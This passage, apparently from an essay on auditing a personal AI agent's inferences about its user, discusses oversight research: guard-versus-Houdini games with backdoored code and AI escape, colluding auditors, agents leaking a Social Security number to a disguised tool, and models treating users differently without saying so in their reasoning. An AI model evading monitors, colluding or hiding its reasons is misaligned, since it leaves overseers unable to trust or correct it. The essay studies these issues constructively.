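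The two cases also involve different kinds of fault. Wheeler knew that independently written programs often fail on the same inputs, but he argued that this hardly matters for his test because a self-copying attack is too elaborate for a second compiler to contain by accident. Mara's agent made an ordinary misjudgement, and a second model could easily make the same one without anyone planning it.

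Wheeler also expected that few people would run the test themselves. Since everyone with a given version of a compiler has the same file, one trusted organisation can test it and publish a digital fingerprint for everyone else to check their copies against. Nobody can do this for Mara's principal model, because there is only one copy of it.

Part of the method still applies. An auditor can check exactly whether the message behind a memory exists, whether Mara wrote it, what date it carries, and whether an entry she deleted has come back. A short conventional program could do most of this, and a programmer could read all of its code. Like Wheeler's test, these checks only show that the record matches its source.

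### Guards who watch one another

Hurwicz offers a way to stop the regress without a final guard. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. Each guard then has a watcher, so three are enough.

For Mara, the auditor could check the agent, a second auditor could check the first, and the agent could point out mistakes in the second auditor's reports. But Hurwicz says this circle works provided that being watched makes the systems truthful, and whether it does is most of what Mara wants to know. Three systems that all misread her bad month would pass one another's inspections, and systems that gain by not reporting one another's mistakes could agree not to report them.

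His other suggestions may be more useful to her. Some rules need no guard at all, because a physical device enforces them, like the spikes in a car park that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. An auditor that runs on a machine with no network connection can't send Mara's secrets anywhere, whatever its maker intended. (She does have to make sure that the machine is really offline, but that is easier than understanding a language model.)

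Hurwicz also points to voters. Officials may be corrupt, and so may their supervisors, but if the supervisors hold elected office, citizens can vote them out. The citizens are then at the top of the chain of supervision, and the officials at the bottom protect them. Mara is in a similar position if she can drop her auditor and hire another. This threat is limited, because she will only use it if she finds out that the auditor has failed her. Hurwicz claims only that enforcement is not always impossible.

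### When the auditor is the weaker model

Simple, old and limited software has advantages as a checker. Wheeler notes that a basic compiler is much easier to verify than a sophisticated one, and it doesn't matter if it is slow. Simplicity may be more of a drawback for an auditor, because it has to make judgements. If Mara runs a small model on her laptop while the vendor runs a large one in a data centre, the agent may be better at justifying its inferences than the auditor is at finding fault with them.

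Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure the effect of such a gap. They had language models of different strengths play each other in four games where a "Guard" tries to catch or contain a "Houdini", and used the results to give each model a separate Elo rating for each role. (In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games in eleven.) They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots.

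From the fitted trends, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a Houdini whose general rating was 400 points above the Guard's.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap | Who gains more from greater general ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one secret killer among the players | 13.5% | Guard |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side after two models argue | 51.7% | Guard |
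| Backdoor Code | An inspector spots a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% | Houdini |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% | Guard |

At this gap, the overseer does badly in all four games. Its success rate is higher in Debate, but a judge who tossed a coin there would be right 50% of the time.

These are estimates from fitted lines, and at least one of them seems pessimistic. In the Backdoor Code games the models actually played, even the strongest Houdinis didn't win much more than half the time against the weakest Guards. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their flawed programs worked as intended, not because they hid the flaws better. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the games are simplified, that they told the Houdinis to deceive, and that Chatbot Arena ratings are an imperfect measure of ability.

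Mara's agent probably isn't trying to deceive anyone, which should make her auditor's job easier. The differences between the games are more useful to her than the percentages. Engels and colleagues recommend forms of oversight in which the Guard starts with an advantage and gains more than the Houdini does as models improve. Checking how many months the evidence covers looks like a task of that kind, since it takes much less skill than working out what Mara would want on reflection.

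They also studied chains, in which a trusted model vets a stronger one, which then vets a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply, and three steps that each work 90% of the time all work about 73% of the time. Several small steps can still work better than one large one, because each Guard then faces an opponent closer to its own level. But when the game strongly favours the Houdini, a single step works best. Adding a third AI to vouch for the second is therefore not automatically safer.

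A later paper, *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), also examines whether stronger models actively exploit weaker supervisors, this time in negotiations. Xu's results suggest that raw ability may not be the main problem. In the easiest version of Xu's leak test, the leaked answer was plainly the wrong kind of thing, such as a blood group in place of an address. A 20-line program with a list of the valid answers scored 100%. Nine language models averaged 60.9%, where guessing would score 50%. Xu found no sign that the more capable models did better, though with only nine models the study could only have detected a large effect. Telling the models what to check raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%.

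Xu also had two leading models review an earlier version of the test used to evaluate the checkers, and both approved all 40 scenarios. A simple statistical analysis then revealed a bias that both had missed, and three of Xu's findings no longer held. The models in the main experiment, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are well behind today's best, and a leaked address is a much clearer error than a misread wish. Still, if Mara has to choose between a stronger auditor with vague instructions and a weaker one with precise instructions, she shouldn't assume that the stronger one is better.

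### When an auditor reduces the trust Mara needs

Mara needs less trust overall if the auditor catches mistakes that would otherwise have hurt her, and if that help is worth more than what she gives up for it. That depends partly on limiting the auditor's powers. An auditor that can only read an export and write a report can do limited damage. If it can also edit her memory file or cancel the agent's messages, she has to worry about its actions as well as the agent's.

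The auditor must also have different blind spots from the agent's, and it must support its challenges with evidence that Mara can open herself. If it only labeled an inference unreliable, she would have no more reason to trust the auditor than the agent.

Mara also needs a way to check whether the auditor is missing errors when it reports none. Hurwicz describes officials who used a sting operation to break up a bribery ring, and Mara could run a small one by adding a few false claims to a copy of her principal model, such as a sister she doesn't have or a dislike of travel based on one cancelled trip. She could then see how many the auditor reports. Independent testers could do the same on a larger scale with invented people and publish the results, because the auditor, unlike the principal model, is the same product for many customers. A good score wouldn't prove that the auditor would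 catch a subtle error about her father, but a bad score would be a good reason to stop using the auditor.

Finally, Mara has to keep doing some of the checking herself. Suppose she used to read her agent's notes and catch three of every ten mistakes. If she stops reading them because she has an auditor, and the auditor catches the same three, she is no safer than before, and another company has her conversations.

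## The case for relying on vendors, the law or professional auditors instead

Using her own auditor would cost Mara money, take up her attention, and give a second company access to her conversations. She could avoid this if the vendor showed her what its agent had inferred, if the law punished vendors who served her badly, or if professionals inspected the agent on everyone's behalf.

### Inspection by the vendor

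The vendor already has everything an inspector could want, including the model's internals. It can study the latent user representation, which no export contains, and can fix a common mistake for all its users at once. People who take this view would rather press vendors for better tools than build a second system that works from partial records.

Google added such a tool, Memory summary, to its Gemini assistant in autumn 2026. It gives users a few paragraphs about their personal details, work and interests, based on what they have told Gemini and what it has picked up indirectly. In TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary*, Eric Hal Schwartz found that it described him remarkably clearly but sometimes confused his real interests with experiments he had run on Gemini. Users can correct an error by describing it in ordinary language, and a separate page, Memory history, shows when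 Gemini added or changed information.

The dates might help Mara more than the summary, because they could show her that "puts family before career" went back only to her bad month.

But Mara can correct only what the vendor chooses to show her. As Schwartz notes, a summary implies that there is more behind it. Hers might read "Her father needs care, and she is close to him", and she would agree with every word while the agent went on ranking her father above any job. This could happen without bad faith, because somebody has to decide what goes into a short summary, and a designer who wants users to feel comfortable has a reason to leave out the guesses most likely to upset them.

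As with Muse, deleting a line doesn't delete the conversation it came from, and TechRadar reports that switching memory off doesn't either. Google's privacy documentation at least makes this clear.

### What vendors let users control

*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) lists every control that lets someone stop or limit what the product does, as described in the policies, help pages and developer documentation for 30 AI assistants and agent platforms from 18 companies. The documents were reviewed in October 2026. The products include OpenAI's Dots and the Meta AI assistant, but not Meta's Muse. The totals below vary because some controls don't apply to every product.

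| Control | Products that document it |
| --- | --- |
| Delete data | 27 of 30 |
| Limit which apps, sites and files an agent can reach | 21 of 28 |
| Require approval before an agent acts | 19 of 28 |
| Turn off or limit memory | 18 of 28 |
| Opt out of model training | 18 of 29 |
| Opt out of the sale or sharing of data for advertising | 14 of 29 |
| Turn off personalisation based on other data | 11 of 28 |
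| Stop proactive suggestions and background activity | 8 of 24 |
| Opt out of analytics and product improvement | 7 of 29 |
| Opt out of review by human staff | 6 of 30 |

Products are better at letting people delete their data than at letting them limit how the company uses it. Users often can't tell what they have agreed to, because companies document the default for only 40% of the settings.

Approval is the control that could have saved Mara's interview, but about a third of the relevant products don't document an approval control. Vendors are also letting software give some approvals. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, now starts interactive sessions in a mode where a classifier approves actions in place of the user. As with Muse's Sentinel, the vendor runs both the agent and the system that checks it.

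Most of these controls are on/off switches, but Mara wants to dispute one conclusion and keep the rest. If she switched off her agent's memory, it would forget about her father and might book her a week abroad when he was having an operation. Kochar and colleagues weren't counting tools for viewing or disputing inferences, so their figures don't show how rare such tools are. For the same reason, their count of products that document a data export, only 5 of 30, is probably too low.

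They also built prototypes to test whether finer controls would work. In one, a user makes eight ordinary searches, on subjects such as signs of anxiety and the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug. A classifier infers facts about the user from these searches and builds a profile covering health, money, housing and employment. If the user has opted out of inference, the search tool discards each inferred fact before it reaches the profile. The search results are the same either way. Another prototype keeps a user's transcripts but never turns them into a model of the user.

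So vendors could offer much better controls without making their products much worse. But the search prototype still computes the inferences and just doesn't store them, so an agent built this way could act on a hasty conclusion within a session. Kochar and colleagues recorded what companies document but didn't test whether the controls work. They point out that users can check that an agent has kept nothing if it runs on their own machine, but have to trust the company if it runs in the cloud.

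### A legal duty of loyalty

People have long had to rely on experts whose work they can't judge. The law treats some of these experts, such as doctors, lawyers and trustees, as *fiduciaries*, who must put the interests of the people they serve first. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that online companies that invite people's trust and collect their data should owe them similar duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. Under his proposal, companies could still make money from the data, but they couldn't win people's trust to get the data and then use it against them.

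Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company's directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders. If the company makes money by holding people's attention and selling advertisements, loyalty to users would conflict with loyalty to shareholders every day, whereas a doctor doesn't face that daily conflict with a patient. They also worried that a vague duty would make the dominant companies look respectable and distract from stronger measures, such as restricting their business models or breaking them up. Balkin answered that directors have to obey the law whatever their shareholders want, so a legislature can put the duty to users first.

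Balkin seems right that the conflict isn't a legal obstacle, but Khan and Pozen are right that it gives companies a constant reason to do as little as the duty allows. Their objection is weaker for a vendor that earns its money from subscriptions. The comparison with a lawyer also fits personal agents better than social networks, since an agent writes letters and makes decisions in someone's name.

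Two later papers apply the idea to AI systems. Anthony Aguirre and three co-authors, in *AI Loyalty* (2020), call a system loyal to the degree that its designers have minimised conflicts of interest, disclosed those that remain, and put the user's interests first. They think loyalty could be a selling point, and they consider ways to encourage it, from market pressure to strict regulation. Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman, in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), set out a procedure for building and auditing such systems. The designer works out the context where the system will operate, identifies its principals, and assesses their best interests. The system must then serve those interests loyally and with suitable care.

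A loyal agent can still misjudge Mara, so the duty of care helps her more than the duty of loyalty. But a duty of care usually requires a reasonable method rather than a correct answer, so the vendor could win a lawsuit by showing that its agent's guesses are generally sensible.

Someone has to bring a case before a duty of loyalty can be enforced. Mara can't complain about an interview she never heard about, and a regulator can't see that her agent misread her. Even if she found the message, she would need the vendor's records to show that the agent relied on a careless inference. People who hire a bad lawyer have this problem too, but they can take the file to another lawyer. The duty would give vendors a reason to be careful with everyone, including people who never check anything, but that reason is weak if hardly anyone can detect a breach.

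### Professional auditors and the new state laws

Companies already pay accountants to examine their books, and several American states now want something similar for AI. A professional auditor can get access that no customer would, and one good audit can protect millions of people. If an agent tends to treat whatever users say when they are upset as a permanent trait, an audit firm could measure that tendency across a large sample of consenting users, while Mara's own auditor would see only her case.

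Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which goes beyond earlier laws in California and New York, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California's governor signed two bills about auditors on 9 September, but neither requires anyone to have an audit.

| Law | Who must have an audit | What the auditors examine | Main date |
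| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of the most powerful models | Compliance with duties that mainly concern catastrophic risk | Yearly audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | The risks of an AI system or model | State sets criteria for auditors by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law | Auditors must register from 1 January 2029 |

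The Illinois audit requirement is strong. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors must get all the materials they reasonably need, and developers must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. But the act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, through events such as a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Misreading an email about a job interview falls far short of that definition. The audit duty also applies only to companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million, so it would almost certainly not cover a 14-person startup like the one behind Instinct.

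SB 813 creates state-approved auditors called independent verification organizations. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes the scheme as voluntary. Companies may want a favourable audit anyway, because under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit done to the scheme's standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone later sues over harm from the system.

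AB 1405 regulates the auditors themselves. From 2029, anyone selling this kind of audit in California must register, and the public will be able to report misconduct. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars auditors from evaluating their own work and makes them list any gaps in their access. The second rule would also suit a personal auditor. However, the report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to show it to the company's users. A firm that sold Mara an AI to check her agent's inferences probably wouldn't have to register, because it wouldn't be assessing whether the vendor complied with the law.

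A narrower California law, SB 1119, deals more directly with the relationship between a person and an AI. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that the governor signed it on 10 September and that it requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. But these audits examine how a chatbot treats children in general.

Federal law may yet change what states can do. There was still no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December 2026, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that neither Utah state legislator Doug Fiefia nor the privacy advocate in the debate expected one within a year. Fiefia also raised the conflict of interest that arises when companies choose and pay their own auditors. The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new auditing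 duties on AI developers. But *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that one of the bill's two sponsors has proposed a rewrite that would leave in place state laws more protective than the federal one.

Legislators could widen these audits to cover how well agents understand people, and that would be worth doing. But Mara still wouldn't learn from an audit whether her agent understands her. If an agent with Muse's 4 million users were right about 99% of them, an auditor could honestly praise it. The agent would still be wrong about 40,000 people, and none of them would learn that from the report.

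### Who would be left without an auditor

Fairness is another argument for shared safeguards. People with money, time and some confidence with software are the most likely to buy an auditor, give it the right files and read its challenges. They are also the most likely to notice an agent's mistakes without one. Someone who has an agent fill in benefit forms because they struggle to read them has more to lose from a wrong inference, but is less likely to have an auditor or to get much from its written reports. If better-off people protect themselves privately, legislators may also hear fewer complaints. Vendors could also start to blame customers for undetected mistakes because they hadn't checked.

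American privacy law has long relied on companies publishing notices and individuals making choices. Kochar and colleagues argue that this asks too much of people, who can't evaluate the practices of every company they deal with, and warn that more controls could bring a repeat of the web's cookie banners. If an auditor sends Mara a challenge every morning, she could start dismissing the challenges without reading them, as many people do with those banners.

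This is a strong objection to making the user's own auditor the main safeguard, but a weaker one to allowing such auditors, since forbidding Mara one wouldn't help the person with the benefit forms. Supporters can also reply that people needn't each buy and set up their own auditor. A library, legal-aid office or disability charity could run one for the people it serves. If one person's auditor finds a mistake caused by a software fault, that may also lead the vendor to fix the fault for everybody, though this wouldn't help with a misreading unique to one person.

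Supporters also argue that the four safeguards can complement one another. The vendor's tools can give the personal auditor data to check, including when the agent made each inference. If the law imposed a duty of loyalty, the personal auditor could find breaches of it, and Mara could use its report as evidence. Professional auditors can measure how often agents misjudge people, and could also test the personal auditors.

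The history of web privacy signals, as Kochar and colleagues tell it, gives this reply some support. An early standard called P3P let websites describe their data practices in a form that browsers could read, and a later one, Do Not Track, let browsers ask sites not to track their users. Nobody could enforce either, and both failed. Their successor, Global Privacy Control, sends a similar request, but California law gives it legal effect, and the attorneys general of three states have brought enforcement actions over it. California will also require every browser to include it from 2027. Compliance is improving slowly. A browser setting is much simpler than an auditor, but here too the user's own tool achieved little until the law made companies respond to it, and the browser requirement will mean that people don't have to go looking for it.

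## What an outside auditor can see and how it can test the agent

An auditor can challenge only what it can find out. Without the vendor's help, Mara's auditor could read her sent mail and see that she had turned down an interview, but it would have to guess why. It could learn more at four levels of access, each closer to the agent's workings than the last.

| Level of access | What the auditor can do | What stays hidden |
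| --- | --- | --- |
| Exported memory files | Read the written inferences and compare them with what Mara typed | Anything the agent uses but never wrote down |
| Action logs | Follow what the agent opened, sent and disclosed, and in what order | Why it acted, and what it left out |
| Questions and paired test requests | Find out whether changing one fact changes the agent's behaviour | Inferences that nobody thought to test |
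| Internal activations | Read some of the model's assumptions about her directly | Whatever the auditor's tools can't translate |

### Exported memory files

Exported files are the easiest to audit because they are in plain language. The auditor can check each line against the messages it is based on, and can compare two exports made a month apart to see what the agent has added. Some vendors' own display tools also show these additions.

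Mara can't tell whether an export is complete by reading it, but she could test this. Suppose she tells the agent that she can't eat walnuts. If her next export doesn't mention walnuts but the agent has stopped suggesting walnut bread, the agent must be using something outside the export, perhaps the earlier conversation.

Even a complete file doesn't show which lines the agent uses. The agent may have written "puts family before career" in March and never used it, or used it every day since.

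### Action logs, and an auditor that reads them

An action log lists the files an agent opened, the tools it called and the messages it sent. If the agent opened the page on Mara's father a second before it answered the employer, the auditor has reason to check whether the page affected the answer, though the agent may open that page before every reply. Logs are less useful for finding omissions. If the agent leaves jobs involving travel off a list it makes for Mara, the log will record only that it made a list.

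Zheng, Chen and Hu describe a working auditor at this level in *AudAgent*. AudAgent runs on the user's own computer and checks whether an agent follows its privacy policy when handling personal data. To turn the policy into precise rules, several language models read it independently, and AudAgent keeps each rule that enough of them find. If four models each judge a rule correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a rule that three of them accept is genuine about 94% of the time. Zheng and colleagues call the independence assumption idealised, since models may share training data. Users can also add their own rules in ordinary language.

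While the agent works, AudAgent captures the traffic between the agent's control program, its language model and any outside tools. A local program picks out personal data such as names and email addresses. AudAgent labels each item with how the agent got it, whether the task uses it, who receives it and how long the agent has kept it. It compares these labels with the rules, marks violations in red in a browser window, and can block them.

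In one demonstration, a user asked an agent to find out more about a friend called Bob and save his details. The user had forbidden the agent to give Bob's email address to outside tools. The agent tried to send the address to a search tool anyway, and AudAgent flagged the attempt.

In another test, agents built on four companies' models all refused to put the user's American Social Security number into a web search. When the researchers disguised the search tool as a file-saving tool, the agents built on Claude and Gemini went ahead, the DeepSeek agent warned the user and asked for confirmation, and only the GPT-4o agent refused. AudAgent blocked the number whichever model the agent used. Newer models may behave better, but a rule the user controls doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

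AudAgent shows that a user's own auditor can watch an agent in real time, but it checks how the agent handles data, not what the agent infers about the user. It would probably have let Mara's refusal through. The message contained her name and went to an employer who already had it, so the agent disclosed nothing improper. AudAgent also assumes that the agent's control program runs on the user's device, but Muse runs in Meta's cloud, where AudAgent couldn't capture the traffic.

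### Questions and paired requests

The auditor can also ask the agent what it assumes. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to take the answers seriously. The study inferred each model's belief about an event from many of its responses, then tested how well the answer to a single question could replace them. For the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the inferred belief. Weaker models' stated probabilities summarized their inferred beliefs much less well.

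These were probabilities of events, not judgements about a user, and a vendor may train its agent not to share guesses about people. Still, Mara's auditor might learn more by asking the agent "how likely is she to accept an interview in another city?" than by asking why it declined. The auditor can compare a probability with what the agent does next, whereas an explanation may sound plausible without being the real reason.

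The auditor can test the agent with paired requests. It sends the same request twice, changing one fact about the user, and compares the results, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of itself. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues used this method on a large scale in *user awareness in frontier models*. They gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 different user identities, mostly by changing an email address and a short memory file. The tasks were all unrelated to who the user was.

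The identities still made a difference. Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had said was 1.4 percentage points lower on average with well-known AI figures than with ordinary users, and 5 points lower with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. A second model searched the reasoning that accompanied the answers and found explicit mentions of the user's identity in only 0.84% of trials. An auditor that only read the agent's logged reasoning would have missed nearly all of these differences.

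The comparison Zhong and colleagues ran on 24 models is a good template because of its controls. They compared Askell with two invented Anthropic employees and two invented people with ordinary Gmail addresses, to separate the effect of her name from the effect of working at Anthropic. Mara's auditor needs controls too. If it deletes a line about her father and the agent behaves differently, it should also delete an unrelated line, in case any edit would have had that effect.

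Small effects take many runs to detect. The auditor needs about 1,500 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of telling a 50% refusal rate from a 55% one, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Large effects take far fewer runs, and an inference that decides whether Mara goes to an interview ought to have a large effect.

A bigger practical problem is where to run the tests. If the auditor sends a fake invitation to Mara's live agent, the agent may add it to her calendar, reply to it, or wrongly infer that more employers are interested in her. She needs a disposable copy of the agent that can't send anything, and the vendor may not offer one. The auditor could give her exported file to another model, but that would test the other model rather than Mara's agent.

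### An audit of Mara's refusal

With the files, the log and a disposable copy of the agent, the auditor can work through five steps.

1. List the inferences in the principal model.
2. Trace each one to its evidence.
3. Look for evidence that is contrary or out of date.
4. Predict what the agent would do if the inference were false, and test the prediction with paired requests.
5. Issue a challenge if the inference still looks weak.

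Suppose Mara's export has 60 lines. The auditor sets aside those that only repeat what she said, such as "her father needs care", and ranks the rest by how much they could harm her if they were wrong. "Puts family before career" ranks well above "likes window seats". The auditor also reads the page on her father and finds "Mara would not leave him for work".

Both lines trace back to three conversations in March. In two of them, Mara says she is exhausted and can't think about anything except her father. The third is about hospital parking. The line on her father's page cites the line on hers, so it adds no evidence.

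Next, the auditor looks for anything that points the other way. In May, Mara asked the agent for job alerts in two cities, and one of them is where the interview was. An email from April mentions that a cousin has moved in with her father, which the agent never recorded. The auditor should look just as hard for support, and it finds some, because Mara cancelled a weekend away in March. (An auditor that looks only for objections will find one to almost any inference.)

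If the agent declined because of this inference, it should mostly stop declining once the inference and its sources are gone. The auditor sends the same invitation ten times to each of five versions of the copy, because the agent's answers vary from run to run. The results might look like this.

| What the copy of the agent has | Times it declines, out of 10 |
| --- | --- |
| Everything it had on the day | 9 |
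| Everything except an unrelated line about window seats | 9 |
| Everything except the two lines about family and work | 8 |
| Neither those two lines nor the three conversations | 1 |
| Everything, plus a note about the cousin | 2 |

If the conversations made no difference, a gap as wide as the one between 9 and 1 would occur by chance about once in a thousand tests. The gap between 9 and 8 could easily be chance. So the refusal depends on what Mara said in March. Deleting the two lines wouldn't have saved her interview, because the agent draws the same conclusion again from the conversations. Telling the agent about the cousin would probably have worked.

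If the agent had declined nine times out of ten in every version, the auditor would have had to rule out the inference as the cause and look for another, such as a clash in her calendar.

The challenge should be short enough for Mara to read over breakfast. It might tell her that the agent declined an interview on 2 June because it expected her not to leave her father, and that it based this expectation on three conversations in March. It might add that she has since asked for job alerts in that city, and that the agent usually accepts when it knows about her cousin. It should also mention the cancelled weekend, link to each item, and ask whether the agent was right. A later section covers what happens if the agent stands by its inference.

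None of these steps measures Mara's reflective wish. They establish only what the agent relied on and how good the evidence was.

### Decoders that read a model's assumptions

The audit would have missed any assumption that the agent never wrote down and the auditor didn't think to test. To find one, an auditor would have to look inside the model. For this, researchers have built *decoders*, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

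Current decoders build on LatentQA, a 2024 method in which a language model receives another model's activations in place of part of its own input, followed by a question in ordinary language, such as whether the other model is being honest. Trainers adjust the first model until its answers match how the other model later behaves.

Researchers need examples with known answers to train a decoder to report what a model assumes about its user, but they can't look those assumptions up. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, got around this by asking the model questions whose answers depend on the assumption. If a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan. The paper calls an assumption inferred this way a *revealed belief*.

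They wrote many invented cases covering 80 traits, such as marital status and how often someone exercises. Each case has a hidden instruction to the model containing a fact about the user, and a question from the user whose answer should depend on that fact. They kept the cases where the model's answer fitted the trait, which left about 79,000 for Llama-3.1 8B and 110,000 for Llama-3.1 70B, the two models they tested. The decoder started as a copy of the model it was to read. It received activations only from the user's question, so that it couldn't read the trait directly from the instruction.

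When Choi and colleagues asked the model directly about the user, it often did well, especially when given multiple-choice options. The decoder's advantage over direct questioning was clearest for gender, where a model may decline to state a guess, and in real conversations, where the clues are subtle.

| Test on real conversations | Decoder | Asking the model directly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8B model, user's actual gender | 61% | 56% |
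| 70B model, user's actual gender | 47% | 26% in free answers, 6% in multiple choice |

The 47% score is no better than tossing a coin between "man" and "woman", but it measures the decoder against the truth about the user, so a decoder that correctly reports a model's mistaken assumption is marked wrong. On the 8B model, the decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time and the user's actual gender 61% of the time. That suits an auditor, because Mara already knows the truth about herself and wants to know what the agent has assumed. The very low scores for direct questioning on the larger model may mean that it more often declines to guess. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models improve, which is in some tension with the finding that the best models' stated probabilities are the most informative. Both could be true if models disclose their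 estimates of events but not their assumptions about the user's gender.

They also checked that the decoder was reading information the model uses. They found small groups of neurons linked to a country, such as 14 for France, and increased their activity. The model behaved more as if the user were French, and the decoder's answers shifted the same way, even though its training had included no such changes to neurons.

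A decoder gives no reasons for its answer, which is a drawback if Mara wants evidence. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by splitting the job between an encoder and a decoder. The encoder, without access to the question, reduces the activations at each word to 16 concepts from a dictionary of 32,768. The decoder answers from those concepts alone, so a person can check which ones it was given. The two were first trained on web text, to predict the next stretch of a passage from the activations on the previous one, and then on 78 of the 80 traits. On the other two, gender and age, the system roughly matched LatentQA when reading Llama-3.1 8B.

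The concepts aren't always useful evidence. In one case where the model had assumed the user was male, the relevant concepts included the names "Jeff" and "Luis", though neither appeared in the conversation. This is a clue to how the model represents men, but Mara couldn't do much with a challenge based on it.

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about training on invented cases. In tests on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, simple classifiers trained on conversations in which the user's traits were stated outright scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar conversations, but only about 0.4 on natural ones. The paper's own method, which learned from natural conversations, scored between 0.66 and 0.68. It asks the model multiple-choice questions about a user, then compresses the model's activations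 into 128 numbers that let a second copy of the model give the same answers without reading the conversation.

One of their 13 traits is the user's emotional state, with "stressed" and "sad" among the options, which is close to what Mara's auditor would look for. They could also change the model's answers about the user by editing the 128 numbers. But the method learns from the model's answers to questions, so it is poorly suited to finding an assumption that the model would deny. The researchers also choose the list of traits in advance. Nobody seems to have tested any of these methods on a trait like "would turn down a job for her father".

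All of these methods need the model's activations, which requires either its weights or the vendor's help. Vendors of closed models release neither activations nor weights, so Mara's auditor can't use a decoder on an agent built on one. It could instead feed her conversations to an open model and read that model's assumptions about her. Holmov and colleagues found that their three models represented users in similar ways. When two models differed about a user and the researchers translated the first model's representation into the second's, the second came to match the first 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 30% for a random translation. The resemblance is real but too weak for the auditor to rely on when telling Mara what her own agent assumes.

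*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) proposes Latent Mirror, a tool for an ordinary user with full access. In its example, a user asks why the assistant keeps suggesting low-sodium recipes and short walks. Latent Mirror finds that the model has inferred a chronic illness from a symptom the user mentioned once, shows the passage, and lets the user suppress the inference and compare the results. Mara needs almost exactly this tool, but nobody has built it. The paper also warns that tools that put activations into words may produce descriptions that the model's workings don't support.

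### The right to see the data

The law can require a vendor to provide the first level of access if it doesn't do so voluntarily. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person. The EU's Court of Justice held in a 2017 case about an examiner's comments on an exam script that this includes opinions and assessments. An entry such as "puts family before career" in an agent's model of its user would almost certainly qualify. The ChatGPT users in the study by Dash and colleagues used such requests to get their saved memories.

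Article 20, on data portability, gives people the right to receive their data in a machine-readable format and, where technically feasible, to have it sent directly to another company. This makes the data easier for an auditor to use, but the right covers only data that the person "provided". In their guidelines, the EU's data-protection authorities interpret this to include data that a company observes, such as a log of someone's activity, but not what the company infers from it, such as a credit score. Mara could therefore transfer her conversations under Article 20, but she would have to request the conclusions that her agent drew from them under Article 15. The company has a month to answer and can extend that by two more, and the agent's inferences may change in the meantime.

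Article 15 also says a copy must not harm other people's rights. A vendor could use this to withhold the page on Mara's father, which contained one of the two important lines. Her father could ask for the page himself if he knew it existed.

The GDPR also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind significant decisions made entirely by automated means. In a 2025 case about a phone company that had refused a woman a contract, the Court of Justice suggested that a company might satisfy this by explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result. A paired request shows this. It is less clear that declining an interview on someone's behalf counts as a decision covered by this right.

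California's privacy law covers inferences more directly. It counts as personal information any inference that a business draws from other personal information to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics or attitudes. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that a business must disclose these inferences to people who ask what it holds on them, even if it generated the inferences internally, but needn't reveal trade secrets such as the algorithm behind them. The opinion carries weight but doesn't bind the courts. The law also exempts many small businesses, possibly including some startups that sell agents.

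Neither right is likely to yield the latent user representation, because the vendor normally has no stored copy by the time a request arrives.

### Whether the auditor may log in

If Mara doesn't want to wait a month for a file, her auditor could log in to her account, read the pages and send test requests, even without the vendor's approval. An American lawsuit over shopping agents bears on whether that would be legal.

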